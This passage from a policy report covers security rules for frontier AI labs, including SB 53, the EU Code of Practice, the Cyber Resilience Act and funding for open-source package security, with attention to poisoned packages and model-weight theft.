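Certificates from auditors are stronger evidence, but they cover less. OpenAI reports ISO 27001 certification and regular SOC 2 audits, and Anthropic reports much the same. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared these and other common standards with the needs of a data centre built to train frontier models. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training.

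The Foundation for American Innovation identifies several gaps in existing security standards that matter for defending against hostile packages. The standards are written for companies that can inspect traffic at the edge of their network, but a training cluster exchanges enormous amounts of data internally, where inspection is often impractical. They also do not sufficiently cover the saved copies of a model that a training run produces, each of which is a portable set of weights. The Foundation still considers the standards a sound base and recommends adding AI-specific rules to them.

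Some tests do involve access, and METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring is the best example. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences, but the announcement preceded the exercise and contained no results. A company that chooses its own tester and decides what to publish can learn a lot from such a test without telling the public much.

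Anthropic's policy requires an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its own procedures. The policy requires a fuller review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also require a fuller review, although that review can stay private. Since July 2026, Anthropic has also had to disclose that each redaction exists, so readers at least know where information is missing.

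Outsiders can check whether a lab has published a framework, changed its promises or holds a certificate, but they cannot currently check how many unreviewed packages run on the same systems as its model weights.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

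The law prevents companies from quietly abandoning such commitments later, as Anthropic says, but only if the commitments are in the document a company files under the law. Anthropic has a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for this purpose and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary, and OpenAI divides its documents similarly. A company could therefore weaken its more ambitious promises without necessarily breaking the law.

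SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a poisoned package copied a frontier model and nobody got hurt, the theft alone would not trigger this duty. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 would close that gap.

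### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to secure their most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still comply with the Act some other way. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers of such models.

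Signatories must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders not backed by a state. They must also protect unreleased weights, limit internal access to them and guard against insiders. These requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

The code leaves the choice of security level to the company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives an example of a more specific promise. It requires a company to meet RAND's SL3 goal before developing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. METR stresses that the code does not prescribe this rule and that the template may not reduce the risk enough.

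OpenAI's public framework does not name the outside attackers the company plans for. It only summarizes what OpenAI prepares under the code, so EU regulators may know more than the public.

The code is much stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one was injured. This is probably the most important legal duty now in place that covers the theft of a frontier model through a compromised package.

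### The Cyber Resilience Act

Laws on AI models barely cover the software packages those models depend on. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer because it covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other rules from 11 December 2027.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents. An incident is severe if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems, so a poisoned release would normally qualify.

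LiteLLM's October release came less than six weeks after these duties began. The company behind LiteLLM sells an enterprise version, so it may count as a manufacturer. If it does, it had one day to warn the authorities. Such warnings are confidential, so the lack of a public record is not evidence that the company failed to send one.

#### Volunteers and foundations

Under the Act, open-source developers' duties depend on their role. Someone who publishes free software without making money from it is not a manufacturer and has none of these duties. An organisation that supports a project over the long term, such as a foundation, is a "steward". It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development, but regulators cannot fine it.

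Most of the responsibility falls on companies that build products from open-source components. From December 2027, they must choose those components carefully, report any flaws they find to the maintainers and keep a software bill of materials. This seems fairer than making volunteers responsible, since the companies earn the money and choose the components.

The rules leave some large gaps in covering the risks of agent software. The bill of materials only has to list direct dependencies, but many companies get LiteLLM indirectly, through other packages. A lab's internal training cluster does not count as a product, so the Act covers OpenAI's desktop app but not the packages that run alongside its model weights.

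### Federal measures in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53, though Anthropic has called for a federal transparency law since 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to go further and require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a law would cover deployers, who are mostly outside the scope of SB 53, but its effect would depend largely on how it defined "secure".

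The federal government, by contrast, has loosened its security requirements for the ordinary software it buys. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that made suppliers to federal agencies declare that they followed secure development practices. Each agency can now decide what to ask suppliers for, including a software bill of materials. NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres does not bind the labs by itself.

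### Who pays for the software labs depend on

A lab that pays to secure an open-source package also protects every competitor that uses it, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among the security problems that have persisted for decades.

Funding for registry security can be fragile. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, applied for a $1.5 million US government grant, partly to develop tools that would automatically check every new package for malware instead of relying on reports. It withdrew in October 2025 because the terms would have restricted its diversity programmes. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it would donate the same amount over two years. PyPI, from which LiteLLM was downloaded about 100 million times in a month, thus depended on one AI company's donation for security work that almost every AI company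 needs.

A larger joint effort followed in March 2026, when the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. The sum is less than 1% of the yearly revenue that Mercor, one of the labs' suppliers, was reportedly earning by June.

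GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which supported 71 projects in 2025, gives each project security training and $10,000. The money is enough to pay for a few weeks of work, such as replacing old publishing tokens and turning on automatic scans, but not for someone to watch a release pipeline all year.

These programmes suit foundations and volunteers better than small companies. LiteLLM is a business with customers, so donors may reasonably expect it to pay for its own security. Yet its October failure began with a key that nobody had revoked, a kind of neglect common in small, overworked teams. Labs and large deployers could help by buying support under ordinary contracts that require regular outside audits. Unlike a donation, such a contract would also give them a right to information.

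### Whether companies should have to disclose attacks

The case for compulsory disclosure is that without it, companies can hide some attacks, such as a theft of research code, and other labs might then be breached by the same method. OpenAI's account of the Axios attack showed other companies which two settings had failed, and TanStack's disclosure helped projects find the same weakness in their own pipelines. A complete record of attacks would also let insurers and researchers estimate how often they succeed, which nobody can do reliably now.

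Critics worry most that disclosure would help attackers. The first attempt to exploit one Langflow flaw came within 20 hours of its publication, and a detailed description of a lab's defences would help a thief. A government database of flaws that have no fix yet would itself be a valuable target. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this risk by letting authorities delay passing on a report when sharing it would be dangerous.

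Disclosure also takes time away from repairs. A 24-hour deadline requires a small team to report while it is still trying to find out what happened, and early reports are often wrong. For example, LiteLLM incorrectly stated that its March packages were live for about 40 minutes. Volunteers already struggle with the number of reports they receive. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws because so many were worthless, often written by AI.

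These objections apply mainly to flaws that have not yet been fixed and to reports that strangers send to maintainers. They are much weaker against publishing the cause of an attack once the company has fixed the problem and replaced its keys. A short confidential warning followed by a public account some weeks later would keep most of the benefit at little risk.

Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to the authorities, and from 2027 California will publish only an annual summary that does not name companies. Regulators may soon know much more about attacks on AI companies, while developers who have to defend the same software packages still rely on what the victims choose to publish.
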